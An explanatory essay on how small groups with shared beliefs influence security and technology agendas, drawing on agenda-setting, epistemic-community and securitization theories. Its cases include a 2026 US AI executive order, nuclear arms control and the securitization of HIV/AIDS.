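# How Small Groups with Shared Ideas Set Priorities in Security and Technology Policy

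## What an agenda is and how influence over it can be tested

The people who run governments and companies face more problems than they can attend to. **Agenda-setting** is the process by which a problem gets their attention or becomes a higher priority. Sometimes a handful of officials, advisers or experts who share a belief about a danger appear to have much of the influence over this process. On 21 May 2026, for example, the White House called off the signing of an executive order on AI and cybersecurity about three hours before the ceremony. *AI Governance by Phone Call*, by the legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, had telephoned President Trump that morning to object. The call may have changed American policy, or it may only have given the president a reason to do what he already preferred.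 Distinguishing between the two explanations requires definitions and a method.

Political scientists began to study agendas around 1960, in reaction to the pluralist view that policy results from competition among groups. According to the encyclopedia entry *Agenda Setting*, E. E. Schattschneider objected that groups do not form on every side of an issue, because the system favours the better-off. If he was right, whoever decides which issues come up has power before anybody votes.

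An **agenda** is the short list of problems to which officials "are paying some serious attention at any given time", in the words of John Kingdon, quoted in the textbook chapter *Agendas and Agenda Setting*. A problem's **priority** is its place on that list, which shows in the time, money and senior staff it gets at the expense of other problems.

*From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) treats getting a problem onto the agenda and getting a remedy adopted as separate stages, and points out that many issues pass the first but fail at the second. The May 2026 order is an example. AI-aided cyberattack was on the White House agenda well before Sacks called, and his objection was to the remedy.

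A **frame** is a way of describing a problem that selects its cause, its victims and its fitting remedy. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, stresses that what a frame leaves out matters as much as what it includes. In American surveys that Entman cites, most people supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question emphasised civil liberties, and most supported mandatory testing when it emphasised public health. The frame also affects which institutions handle the problem, since public health belongs to health departments, which test people, while civil liberties belong to courts and anti-discrimination offices, which may protect people from the test. Some American officials have since framed epidemics as threats to national security. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, whose argument Think Global Health summarises, counts HIV/AIDS among the issues that have stretched the term "national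 security" almost beyond recognition.

Experiments show that wording alone can reverse a choice. In a study that Entman describes, Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the safe option was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72 percent chose it. When the same option was described as 400 people dying, 22 percent did. The participants were answering a question on paper, and a minister with a staff and a week to think may be harder to sway.

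### Ideational groups and their neighbours

An **ideational group** is a small set of people whose main bond is a shared belief about a problem and its remedy. Members may hold office or own shares, but those interests do not explain why they act together. A lobby has a material stake and will change its arguments before it gives up that stake. A bureaucratic faction defends a department's mission and budget, so one expects its members' views to shift when they change jobs. A mass movement may hold its beliefs just as strongly, but it works through numbers and public pressure, while an ideational group must rely on access to decision-makers. A formal committee exists because someone appointed it, and its members need not share any belief.

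In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on expert networks, Haas (1992) made similar distinctions for the narrower class of recognised experts. He asked whether a group's members share causal beliefs (about what leads to what) and principled beliefs (about what is worth pursuing). Interest groups and social movements share principled but not causal beliefs, professions share causal but not principled beliefs, and the networks that interested Haas share both. He proposed that these networks, unlike interest groups, would withdraw from the debate if evidence undermined their causal beliefs.

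A group's readiness to give up a failed theory is a less reliable mark of sincere belief than it looks, because beliefs change slowly in the face of new information. Jacobs (2013) makes this point in *Process-tracing the Effects of Ideas*, citing Sheri Berman's history of the German Social Democrats. Under the Weimar Republic, the party held to Marxist doctrine and refused to court voters beyond the working class or try Keynesian remedies for unemployment, though it had strong electoral reasons to do both. So a group that persists after its theory has failed may be sincere, and persistence against its own interests is better evidence of belief than readiness to retreat.

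Often a person's beliefs and financial interests favor the same action, so there is no sacrifice to observe. Sacks sees the United States in a potentially existential race with China and thinks regulation would make it fall behind, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). His firm also has stakes in SpaceX and many AI start-ups. Some administration officials privately looked into whether he could profit from blocking regulation, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. Both his beliefs and his firm's investments give him reason to oppose regulation, so a phone call opposing it doesn't by itself reveal his motive.

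Jacobs advises investigators to look for cases where a person's views and interests diverge. They can ask whether the person held the view before acquiring the stake, whether the view survives when the stake changes, and whether it extends to issues on which the person has nothing to gain. Jacobs also notes that leaders try to appoint people who already share their goals, so agreement between a president and an adviser is weak evidence of who persuaded whom.

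### Why security and technology decisions may be open to small groups

Attention is scarce throughout government, but security and technology policy have other features that may help a small group. Secrecy excludes most potential critics from the discussion. Few people make the decisions, and sometimes only one person does. Frazier and Rozenshtein describe an AI policy that depends on whomever the president last spoke to. The issues are also technical. Haas argues that officials who face an unfamiliar problem ask specialists about causes and effects, and that the answers can shape how the officials see their own interests. A crisis strengthens the specialists' influence, because established procedures break down and leaders become unsure even of who their allies are.

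Feedback is also rare. Drawing on the philosopher Jon Elster, Haas notes that decision-makers can at best list the possible outcomes, without putting probabilities on them. An economic forecast can be checked within a year or two, but a warning of a surprise nuclear strike or a biological attack can go untested for decades. If the attack never comes, those who gave the warning can credit the precautions.

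A rich company with its own engineers can exploit secrecy, complexity and a small number of decision-makers at least as well as a group with shared ideas can. Signé reports the argument of Khanal and colleagues that the largest technology firms have become "super policy entrepreneurs" that highlight some problems over others, present their own platforms as the remedy, and pay for lobbying and research. Conditions that favour influence are therefore a reason to look for a group's influence, but they don't show that it had any.

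### Four tests of influence

A claim that a group influenced a decision contains four smaller claims, and each can fail separately.

One test is whether the group held the idea before the decision-makers took it up. In a study that Jacobs discusses, Peter Hall showed that monetarism had taken hold among American economists, and then among British think tanks and journalists, before British economic policy changed. Jacobs thinks the case for an idea's influence is usually weak without evidence that others held it earlier. He makes an exception for an idea that the decision-maker invented, since it would leave no earlier trace.

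The idea must also have reached the people who decided. A group can pass this test of access through meetings and memoranda or by getting its members appointed. Margaret Weir used appointments to explain why Keynesian economics entered American government sooner than British government, but less securely. The American government fills many posts from outside, so Keynesians got in during the 1930s but could leave just as easily. In Britain, career officials ran the Treasury and kept newcomers out until the Second World War forced them to let Keynesians in. The Keynesians then stayed, and their principles dominated British economic policy for about thirty years.

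Uptake means that the group's wording or remedy appears in the decision. Alastair Iain Johnston's study of Chinese arms control shows why access alone does not establish influence. Many Chinese officials had spent time at Western security institutes before China became more cooperative, so it was plausible that they had absorbed Western ideas. But Johnston found that China had largely accepted agreements that put few limits on its military and rejected those that imposed substantial, binding ones. He concluded that the imported ideas had not produced the change.

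The last test is counterfactual difference, meaning that without the group, the decision would have differed in substance, strength or timing. This is the hardest test because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. The president did sign an order, which the White House released on 2 June 2026, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the order asked companies for up to 30 days of government access to new models before release. The draft had provided for up to 90. So the call affected at most the order's strength and timing, not whether there would be one. *Who killed Trump's AI order?* in Gulf News reports that technology companies had pressed for 14 days, which could also explain the shorter period.

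### Process tracing

**Process tracing** reconstructs a decision step by step from records to test which causes were at work. The investigator lists the rival explanations, works out what traces each would have left, and looks for them. Some traces prove much more than others. In *Understanding Process Tracing*, Collier (2011) grades them using the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse vanishes and its trainer, John Straker, dies of a blow to the head.

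The weakest kind of evidence is a straw in the wind. Straker had a bill for expensive women's clothing in his pocket, which hints that he needed money and might have fixed a race to get it. A hoop test can rule out a suspect but can't prove guilt. A man named Simpson carried a possible weapon, so he remains a suspect. A smoking gun strongly supports a hypothesis, though its absence does not refute it. The stable boy's drugged supper came from Straker's household, so the plot must have begun there. Doubly decisive evidence confirms one explanation and eliminates all the others. A single piece of evidence rarely does this in social science, so researchers usually have to combine several weaker ones.

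Priority and access are hoop tests. They rule out a group that came too late or never reached the deciders, but passing both shows only that a group could have mattered. Uptake can come close to a smoking gun, especially if the decision contains an oddity, such as an unusual threshold or a factual mistake, that only the group had put forward.

Jacobs's account of British pensions shows how a sequence of steps can support a counterfactual. Ministers first designed a pension scheme with a full fund and sent it to a committee of civil servants. The committee rejected it because its members had long distrusted politicians with money and did not expect them to leave the fund alone. The fund does not appear in the records again, and in 1925 the government adopted pay-as-you-go pensions, in which each year's taxes pay for that year's benefits. This suited politicians because it spared voters the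 cost of building up a fund, but electoral interest seems a weak explanation, since the ministers had proposed the fund and the civil servants who rejected it did not face elections. The civil servants may have been guessing what ministers would eventually want, but Jacobs thinks this unlikely because ministers had drawn up the plan themselves. Without the committee's distrust of politicians, the fund would probably have stayed under consideration.

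### Standing traps

Groups whose advice was ignored leave few records, and hardly anyone writes about them, so a collection of well-documented cases will contain too many successes. Jacobs makes the related point that a scholar who studies only the decisions in which ideas were most likely to matter will overestimate how much ideas matter in general.

Silence in the records is also hard to interpret, because people seldom state a belief that everyone in the room takes for granted. But it can be informative when the records are nearly complete. Jacobs found that the officials who designed Germany's 1889 pension scheme thought of it as insurance. The money was gone within thirty years, yet nobody in the transcripts raised the danger of a later government taking the fund, even though some of those present would have strengthened their own case by raising it.

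Participants also overstate or conceal their role. Officeholders present self-interest as public benefit, both at the time and later in memoirs and interviews. Others would rather not be known to have taken part. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg spoke to Trump between the evening before the planned signing and the next morning. Gulf News reported that Musk and Meta, Zuckerberg's company, both insisted the conversations came after the president had decided. Whether the two men influenced the decision depends on the order of events within a few hours, and the people who know that order have reasons to distort it.

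The hardest problem is that a leader may adopt an idea because it suits a decision already made, and may pick experts to justify it. Those experts will seem to pass the tests of priority, access and uptake even though they did not influence the decision. Jacobs suggests watching for longer, because experts chosen for cover may stay in post after the politician leaves, and what they do then is better evidence of their own influence. Haas also warns against dismissing such experts, because some of them move policy towards goals their patrons never intended.

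### What different kinds of evidence can show

Experiments come closest to observing a counterfactual because they include a control group, and statistics can show which signals officials tend to follow. Both measure averages, so they cannot identify who tipped a particular decision. Archives can when minutes and drafts survive, but governments open them decades later and officials choose what goes in. For recent decisions, interviews can establish the order of events while memories are fresh, though vanity can distort people's accounts. Ethnography, in which a researcher lives or works among the people studied, is good at showing what holds a group together but poor at showing what would have happened without it. Press accounts appear quickly but depend on anonymous sources who want something. Company documents show what a firm committed to and when, but seldom record who argued for it or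 who lost.

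## Theories of how a problem wins officials' attention

Investigators can use three main theories from political science to decide what evidence to look for. All three assume that officials have limited attention, but they differ on how much a small group can do and how long it has to wait.

### Multiple streams

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon studied how health and transport issues came to the attention of the US federal government. He started from the "garbage can" model of organisations by Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen. In this model, as Signé explains, problems, solutions, participants and opportunities to make decisions exist independently and combine unpredictably, so an organisation can have a solution before it has a problem to apply it to. The University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making* quotes Kingdon's observation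 that people may promote a solution to keep their jobs or enlarge their units, and carry it from one decision to the next.

Kingdon simplified the model to three "streams" that usually run separately. The problem stream consists of the conditions that officials think they should do something about. Few conditions reach this stream, and attention to them is brief. Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, explain that attention may jump to a problem after a **focusing event**, something sudden and visible such as an air crash or an attack. It may also jump because people sense that somebody already has a good remedy.

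Proposals develop in the policy stream, among specialists such as researchers, congressional staff, budget officials and analysts for interest groups, who try out ideas over lunch, in papers and at hearings. The proposals compete, combine and change, often for years. Kingdon compared this process to natural selection in a "primeval soup" and called the gradual persuasion of the specialists "softening up". A proposal tends to survive if the specialists come to think it feasible, affordable and compatible with their values.

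The political stream includes the public mood, pressure from parties and interest groups, and the beliefs of officeholders. It can change overnight, because an election may bring in people who want a remedy their predecessors refused to consider.

A **policy window** is a short period in which a problem, an available remedy and political willingness coincide. Attention moves on faster than anyone can design a good remedy, so the remedy has to be ready before the window opens. For example, Congress expanded the powers of the US Food and Drug Administration in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects. According to Daniel Carpenter's history of the agency, people in and around it had already spent more than a decade working out what a stronger regulator should do and the scientific case for it. Their work explains much of the reform's content, while the tragedy explains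 its timing. When a group claims credit for a decision that followed a disaster, its influence is more likely to show in the decision's content than in its timing.

### What an entrepreneur needs

Somebody has to connect the remedy to the problem while the window is open. Kingdon called this person a **policy entrepreneur**, an advocate who spends time, reputation or money to get a problem and a favoured remedy adopted. He wrote that entrepreneurs "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand" (quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*). They may be ministers, civil servants, lobbyists or private citizens.

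According to *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change* (Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, 2024), a policy entrepreneur needs a persuasive story about the problem, a solution prepared before the campaign for attention begins, and a moment when policymakers will listen. To get these, entrepreneurs rely on wide contacts, a team, a sense of how others will receive a proposal, and a willingness to risk their own reputations. A large budget helps but isn't essential, which is one reason a few officials or academics can sometimes compete with an industry.

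Several people can divide the work of drawing attention to a problem and getting a policy adopted. *Alive and Kicking at 40* (Zohlnhöfer and Herweg 2024) describes "problem brokers", who persuade policymakers that some condition is a public problem, and "political entrepreneurs", such as ministers, who take up somebody else's idea and win a majority for it through concessions and package deals. An investigator who looks for one person behind a policy could therefore miss a group in which one member wrote the plan and another held office.

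Petridou and colleagues also distinguish fast-burning crises from creeping ones. A fast-burning crisis leaves little time to compare options, which favours whoever already has a plan. In a creeping crisis, such as the slow growth of a rival's arsenal, the entrepreneur first has to convince people that there is a crisis.

Kingdon did not think entrepreneurs could create their own opportunities. According to Cairney and Jones, he compared them to surfers waiting for a big wave, who need skill to ride it but cannot create it.

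### Punctuated equilibrium

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones tried to explain why most policies barely change for years and a few change enormously. A government handles thousands of issues at once by leaving each to its own community of specialists, while Congress and the president can deal with only a few at a time. Policy changes in small steps as long as an issue stays with the specialists, and large changes tend to come when it reaches Congress or the president.

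Sometimes a single interest controls the specialist community, which Baumgartner and Jones call a policy monopoly. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, explain that a monopoly depends on a policy image, a mixture of facts and emotional appeals that makes the existing arrangement look right. American nuclear power had such an image while people associated it with economic progress and technical expertise, but the monopoly began to collapse when opponents associated it with danger and environmental damage.

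Opponents of a monopoly can also try **venue shopping**, which means taking an issue to whichever institution is most likely to decide it in their favour, such as a court, a state legislature or a different congressional committee. A new image of the issue gives outsiders a reason to claim authority over it, and once they are involved they tend to spread that image further.

The result is positive feedback, in which a small change leads to larger ones. Baumgartner and colleagues give the example of the United States in the late 1960s, when crime was rising and riots had broken out in many cities. Press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings on crime rose together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues say it is impossible to tell whether coverage, concern or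 hearings were the primary cause. A group that started such a process may have mattered a great deal and still be impossible to identify from the trends.

In such a contest, a small group of officials with a shared belief may be the outsiders who change the image, or it may hold the monopoly and use that control to keep an issue off the agenda.

Baumgartner and Jones give less weight than Kingdon to gradually winning over specialists. In Cairney and Jones's summary of their view, a venue with no commitment to the existing policy may adopt a radical remedy before specialists have come to accept it. A group that fails to persuade the experts may therefore succeed by taking its proposal to such a venue.

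### What budgets show

If attention works this way, the effects should appear in public spending. Suppose a government has 100 programmes. In one year, 48 of their budgets rise by 2 percent, 48 fall by 2 percent, two rise by 50 percent and two fall by 50 percent. The standard deviation of these changes, the usual measure of their spread, is about 10 percentage points.

If the changes had the same spread but followed a normal distribution (a bell curve), about 16 of the 100 budgets would change by 2 percent or less, and about 79 would change by between 2 and 20 percent. A change of 50 percent or more would occur about once in a million budget changes. Compared with the bell curve, the invented government's changes have a high peak of tiny changes, no moderate changes (the "shoulders" of the curve), and fat tails of four huge changes. One measure of this shape, l-kurtosis, is 0.123 for a normal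 distribution and increases as the tails get fatter. It is about 0.5 for the invented government.

Changes in real budgets have a similar distribution. *Explaining Punctuations*, which covers US federal spending from 1947 to 2009, reports a high central peak, extremely wide tails and few moderate changes in between.

Limited attention would produce this pattern. Officials ignore most programmes in most years, so most budgets hardly move. Problems build up in the neglected programmes, and when officials notice one, they make up for the delay with a large correction. In 1974 and 1975, for example, the US budget for housing assistance went from $7.5 billion to $147 billion. If officials instead adjusted every programme in proportion to many small, independent signals about how it was doing, the changes should roughly form a bell curve.

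The pattern fits the theory but doesn't show what drew officials' attention in a particular case. A war produces the large budget changes that make up a fat tail, whether or not anybody lobbied for the spending. Large changes can also happen gradually. Spending on Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, rose from $19 billion in 1967 to almost $500 billion in 2014, mostly in steady increases. If a group changed a budget by 3 percent a year for decades, its influence would be hard to see in a chart of annual changes.

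### Advocacy coalitions

Paul Sabatier developed the advocacy coalition framework in the late 1980s for decades-long disputes, such as those over pollution and energy. An **advocacy coalition** is a group of people from agencies, legislatures, interest groups, universities and the press who share basic beliefs about a policy field and coordinate their efforts, often for a decade or more.

Sabatier ranked beliefs by how hard they are to change. Deep core beliefs are general convictions, for example about how much liberty a state may take away for safety. Policy core beliefs apply those convictions to one field and include views on how serious a danger is, who causes it, and whether government or business should deal with it. Secondary beliefs concern details such as the size of a budget or the wording of a rule. When evidence goes against a coalition, its members give up secondary beliefs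 first and defend their core beliefs. As Sabatier would expect, the Weimar Social Democrats held to Marxist doctrine even though it lost them many votes.

Opposing coalitions can therefore compromise on details for years without changing the basic direction of policy. The direction usually changes when something outside the dispute, such as an election or an economic crisis, shifts money, offices or public support from one coalition to the other. Coalitions may also learn slowly from evidence, or settle when neither side can bear the stalemate any longer.

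An ideational group is usually much smaller than a coalition, though it may supply a coalition's arguments. *Who Is a Stream?* (Mukherjee and Howlett, 2015) brings coalitions into Kingdon's theory alongside epistemic communities, which are networks of recognised experts, and "instrument constituencies", whose members are attached to a particular policy tool. These members can be expected to propose their tool for one problem after another, whereas people worried about a danger would probably be willing to change tools.

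Sabatier and his colleagues also observed that people in long disputes come to overestimate their opponents' power and malice, a tendency they called the "devil shift". An opponent's claim that a small group controlled a decision therefore needs as much caution as the group's own boasts.

### One issue under three theories

Suppose ten naval officers and telecommunications engineers believe a hostile state could cut the undersea cables that carry their country's internet traffic. They want the government to own a fleet of repair ships. For eight years, a small office in the transport ministry remains responsible for the cables. It deals mainly with the cable companies and regards breaks as a commercial matter. Then a ship's anchor cuts two cables, and the country's banks go offline for a day. Within six months, the government buys four repair ships.

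Kingdon would look for whoever had the plan ready and connected it to the outage. He would expect ministers to decide quickly, before attention to cables faded, and only if they were already willing to spend. The archives should contain drafts written before the outage and revised as specialists objected, perhaps from twelve ships to four. They might also show the same ships in an earlier proposal to create shipyard jobs. If the ministry thought of repair ships only after the outage, the group cannot claim to have had the idea first.

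Baumgartner and Jones would pay more attention to how the transport office lost control of cable policy. In their theory, the people who matter are those who redefined cables as a defence issue and took it to a defence committee or the navy. They would expect policy to change suddenly after years of little change, and the shift may be out of proportion to the accident. Budgets would stay flat, then press coverage, hearings and public concern would jump at the same time, and a new body in charge of cables would survive after the public lost interest. No single person need have been essential, since another accident or campaigner could have set off the same process.

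In Sabatier's theory, the ten would belong to a larger coalition of naval officers, engineers and sympathetic legislators. Their opponents would be the cable companies and the transport officials who think businesses should pay for their own risks. The purchase would follow a long dispute in which the outage strengthened one side. Testimony from a decade or more should show the same people on the same sides, including in related disputes over ports and satellites. They would have bargained over the number of ships but refused to compromise on whether the state should own any.

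The theories differ most on what would have happened without the ten. Kingdon would expect the outage not to have led to the ships, unless somebody else had a remedy ready. Sabatier would expect other members of the coalition to have pressed the same case. Baumgartner and Jones would still expect a large reaction, though perhaps with a different remedy. Studying a similar country that had an outage but no such group would help to decide between the theories.

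### Objections and replies

The multiple streams framework is hard to disprove. According to Zohlnhöfer and Herweg, its central hypothesis is that agenda change becomes more likely if a window opens, the streams are ready, and an entrepreneur promotes the change. A researcher who already knows whether the agenda changed can judge the streams' readiness to fit that outcome. Testing the hypothesis therefore requires judging readiness without knowing the outcome. In the invented case, a researcher would have to ask before the outage whether specialists accepted the plan and whether ministers would pay for it.

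Kingdon's framework has been applied widely, but often superficially. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg cite reviews that found 645 peer-reviewed articles in English that applied it between 2000 and 2022. Cairney and Jones examined 41 studies, most of them from a list that Nikolaos Zahariadis, one of the framework's main developers, had drawn up to illustrate its use. Few of the 41 engaged seriously with wider policy theory, and some did not fully grasp Kingdon's own concepts. An earlier review of 311 applications found that most used Kingdon superficially. Cairney and Jones blame a low "barrier to entry", since a researcher can read one book, or a couple of chapters, and publish a case study without testing any hypothesis.

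Zohlnhöfer and Herweg reply that some of this criticism is out of date. Scholars have since written explicit hypotheses, agreed on better ways to measure the concepts, and tested parts of the theory statistically. They concede that most studies are still case studies and that researchers can use the framework just to tell stories. Their reply establishes that researchers can now test the theory properly, but not that the tests support it.

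Research on entrepreneurs overrepresents successes, because researchers often begin with a successful reform and then look for the person who pushed it. In studies that include failures, entrepreneurs may well improve a reform's odds, but they don't guarantee success, and some reforms succeed without them. Michael Mintrom found that American states were more likely to reject an education reform when no entrepreneur championed it. But campaigners in three American states failed to change the degree requirements for nurses, while a fourth state made the change without a campaigner. Australia adopted a national drought programme without an entrepreneur, while several entrepreneurs in the United States failed to get such a programme adopted.

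The advocacy coalition framework works best on old disputes. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, point out that coalitions around a new issue are still forming and that some participants don't yet know what they want. Policy entrepreneurs may then be able to choose which established policy field the issue joins, a tactic Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". A small group that arrives early could have unusual influence over how the sides form, which may be hard to detect once people take the sides for granted.

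The theories also come from open domestic politics. Kingdon studied health and transport policy, and the evidence for punctuated equilibrium usually comes from press coverage, hearings and published budgets. Decisions that a few people make in secret leave little evidence of this kind, and there is no public mood about a danger people haven't heard of.

Zohlnhöfer and Herweg describe a version of multiple streams for authoritarian governments, in which the leader dominates the political stream and specialists shape their proposals to fit what they think the leader will approve. Secret decisions in a democracy may work in much the same way. But van den Dool and Qiu (2025), in *Policy processes in China*, reviewed 178 multiple-streams studies of China and found that education and social policy were the most common subjects. Evidence that the theory works in a closed political system is therefore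 not yet good evidence that it works for secret decisions.

Research on budgets suggests how secrecy might affect officials' attention. Rey, Epp and Baumgartner (2015), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Public Budgeting in Authoritarian and Democratic Brazil*, found that Brazil's budgets were somewhat more punctuated under dictatorship than under democracy. They attribute this partly to a democracy's greater capacity to process information. If they are right, a closed circle of officials should neglect problems for longer and then react more sharply, because fewer people can warn it. The difference was modest, though, and the study covers only one country.

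Facts are also scarcer in secret decisions. The multiple streams framework assumes ambiguity, meaning that people can reasonably describe the same problem in different ways, and more information may not end the disagreement. *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process* (Hemesath and Wenzelburger, 2026) extends the framework to cover uncertainty, which is a lack of facts, such as how many missiles a rival has. A group with access to classified estimates may gain influence by supplying those facts, without having to win an argument over how to describe the problem.

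*Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2017) suggests that the size of the setting also matters. Kingdon's description of entrepreneurs as surfers fits large political systems, but in small ones they can be more like Poseidon, who commands the waves. Secret decisions usually involve few people, so on this view an entrepreneur inside the circle could have more control than Kingdon allowed. People outside the circle have few other institutions to turn to, and leaking is one of their remaining ways to move the issue to another venue.

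## Theories of how experts and officials define a threat

Kingdon, Baumgartner and Jones explain how a danger gets officials' attention, but not how officials come to see it as a danger. In the 1950s, no country had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so leaders had to rely on theories about what might start one. Haas studied the experts who supply such theories, while a group of scholars in Copenhagen studied the politicians who announce that something threatens a nation's survival.

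### Epistemic communities

Haas defines an **epistemic community** as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge. Its members share both principled and causal beliefs, a combination that sets them apart from interest groups and professions. They also share notions of validity, meaning that they agree on what counts as good evidence in their field. Finally, they have a common policy enterprise, meaning that they apply their skills to the same set of problems, presumably in the belief that this will make people better off.

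The members of an epistemic community need not be natural scientists or belong to one discipline, but they must share a standard for testing whether their beliefs are right. This makes the definition narrower than that of an ideational group. Ten army officers convinced that a neighbour is about to invade may act together for years without such a standard.

Haas attributes experts' influence to officials' uncertainty about unfamiliar problems. Experts can tell officials where the country's interest lies, or point out features of the problem and let officials draw their own conclusions. Officials then tend to hand some responsibility to the experts, and those who take posts in ministries and international organisations can keep their influence after a crisis has passed. Sometimes experts cause alarm themselves, as when news of a scientific discovery worries voters and ministers at the same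 time.

Uncertainty alone does not make experts likely to persuade. According to *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), which applies the idea to AI researchers, experts also need access to top decision-makers and agreement among themselves. They are more likely to succeed if they get involved early, when they can set the terms of the debate and specialists still handle the issue.

The political scientist Mai'a Cross considers a group's cohesion more important than its level of expertise, according to *The Influence of Epistemic Communities on International Political Negotiations* (2023), a study of talks on space debris. Haas observes that when the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions, officials tend to settle the issue on political grounds. A cohesive group can still be wrong, because people can reach agreement by excluding those who disagree.

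The idea of epistemic communities has less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Cross (2013) criticized most research since 1992 for studying only groups of scientists, often in a single case.

### American arms control

In the journal issue that Haas introduced, Emanuel Adler applied the idea to the American scientists and strategists who developed nuclear arms control. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, many of them worked at Harvard, MIT or the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force. They wanted to make war less likely while nuclear weapons remained, and unlike campaigners for disarmament, they did not expect to get rid of the weapons.

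The group fits all four parts of the definition. Its members believed that enemies could share an interest in avoiding nuclear war. They thought such a war might start if either side feared losing its missiles in a surprise attack, since that side would be tempted to fire first. With no nuclear war to study, they judged arguments by game theory, engineering calculations and abstract models. They shared the goal of negotiating limits that would leave each side able to retaliate.

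The theory implied that even a shield against missiles could be dangerous. A country whose rival had a good one could no longer be sure of retaliating, so it would have a reason to build more missiles and, in a crisis, to use them early. The group therefore wanted both sides to limit their defences.

The experts gained access to government under President Kennedy. In 1961, Jerome Wiesner of MIT became his science adviser, and Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, came to share the group's view of missile defence. Soviet leaders at first did not, and at a 1967 summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, Premier Alexei Kosygin told the Americans that defence was moral and offence was immoral. Meanwhile, scientists from the two countries were discussing such questions at informal meetings, including the Pugwash conferences. In 1972, the two governments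 signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors per site.

Adler argues that the American government chose the experts' theory as its basis for negotiation and that the theory then spread to the Soviet Union. The group clearly passes the tests of priority and access. The evidence of uptake is also strong, because the two rivals promised in the treaty to leave most of their cities undefended, and it is hard to see why anyone would have proposed this without the theory.

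The United States and the Soviet Union might have limited missile defences even without the experts' writings, though perhaps less strictly or later. Defences were expensive, an attacker could overwhelm them by adding warheads, and Soviet leaders had reason to fear a race against better American technology. The effect of the informal meetings is even less certain. They may have made Soviet negotiators readier to accept strict limits, but the Americans might have obtained such limits through official talks alone.

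A similar network worked on nuclear cooperation between the United States and Russia in the 1990s. According to *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, many of the resulting programmes eventually faltered, and observers have often blamed high-level politics and changing national interests. If they are right, experts can start cooperation that they cannot sustain. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), which cites Adler, nevertheless urges AI researchers to take on a task comparable to that of the arms controllers.

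### Securitization

Experts can describe a danger, but usually only a politician can declare it a matter of national survival. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde analysed such declarations in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They and their colleagues are known as the Copenhagen School.

**Securitization** means that a speaker presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something so that an audience accepts measures it would not normally tolerate. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, President George W. Bush presented terrorism as a threat to the United States, and the American public and Congress accepted measures that included war in Afghanistan and wider powers of surveillance.

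The Copenhagen School borrowed the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea that people use words to do things as well as to describe them. Someone who says "I bet you ten pounds" has made a bet. Ole Wæver thought that calling something a security issue was a similar act, because the speaker claims a right to set aside the usual rules. He and his colleagues generally preferred to keep issues in ordinary politics, where people can debate them openly.

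Anyone can make a **securitizing move**, an attempt to present an issue as a threat to survival. The move succeeds only if the relevant audience accepts it. Some scholars also require that exceptional measures follow, though others think an audience can accept a threat without anyone acting on it. *Emergency measures?* (McDonald, 2024) lists conditions that make success more likely, including the speaker's position and the history people associate with the threat. A small group without high office can therefore draft the speech but needs a president or minister to deliver it.

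The group would then exert its influence by getting the leader to make the move. McDonald notes that the framework does little to explain why some issues become the subject of such moves and others don't. Two cases help explain this.

### HIV/AIDS and climate change

On 10 January 2000, Vice-President Al Gore chaired the UN Security Council's first meeting on the effects of an epidemic. In April, the Clinton administration declared AIDS a threat to American national security. It gave the lead on policy to the National Security Council, the president's main forum for foreign and defence policy, which had never handled an epidemic. It also asked Congress for $254 million, twice the earlier level. Yet fewer than one in 200 Americans had the virus, and new drugs had sharply reduced deaths.

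Roxanna Sjöstedt tried to explain the declaration in a chapter of Balzacq's *Securitization Theory* (2011). She examined who was describing AIDS, and in what terms, in newspapers, speeches, congressional debates and UN documents. In the early 1980s, Americans saw it mainly as a problem of gay men and drug users, and later as a health problem that could affect anyone. From the mid-1990s, their attention turned to Africa. Sjöstedt's search for texts on HIV and Africa found 66 from 1993 and 270 from 1999. The UN's Economic and Social Council also changed its language, calling AIDS a global concern in a 1994 resolution and referring to a serious threat and a fight in one from 1996.

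By 2000, the administration was arguing that AIDS could bring down foreign governments and set off ethnic wars. With this argument, it could call the disease a security threat without claiming that it endangered many Americans. The administration was also preparing for bioterrorism, which may have made the link between disease and security seem less strange.

Sjöstedt credits UN officials, members of Congress, journalists and campaigners together with gradually making the idea familiar, until the president had an opportunity to act on it. Ron Dellums, for instance, pressed the issue as a congressman and later led an advocacy group. But her evidence is mostly that public language changed before the decision, and she concedes that the direct effect of international organisations on American decision-makers is not obvious. Internal White House memoranda would be better evidence of who persuaded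 whom.

The declaration was clearly a securitizing move, but its success is debatable. Asking Congress for money and changing which office leads are ordinary acts of government, and nobody suspended any rules.

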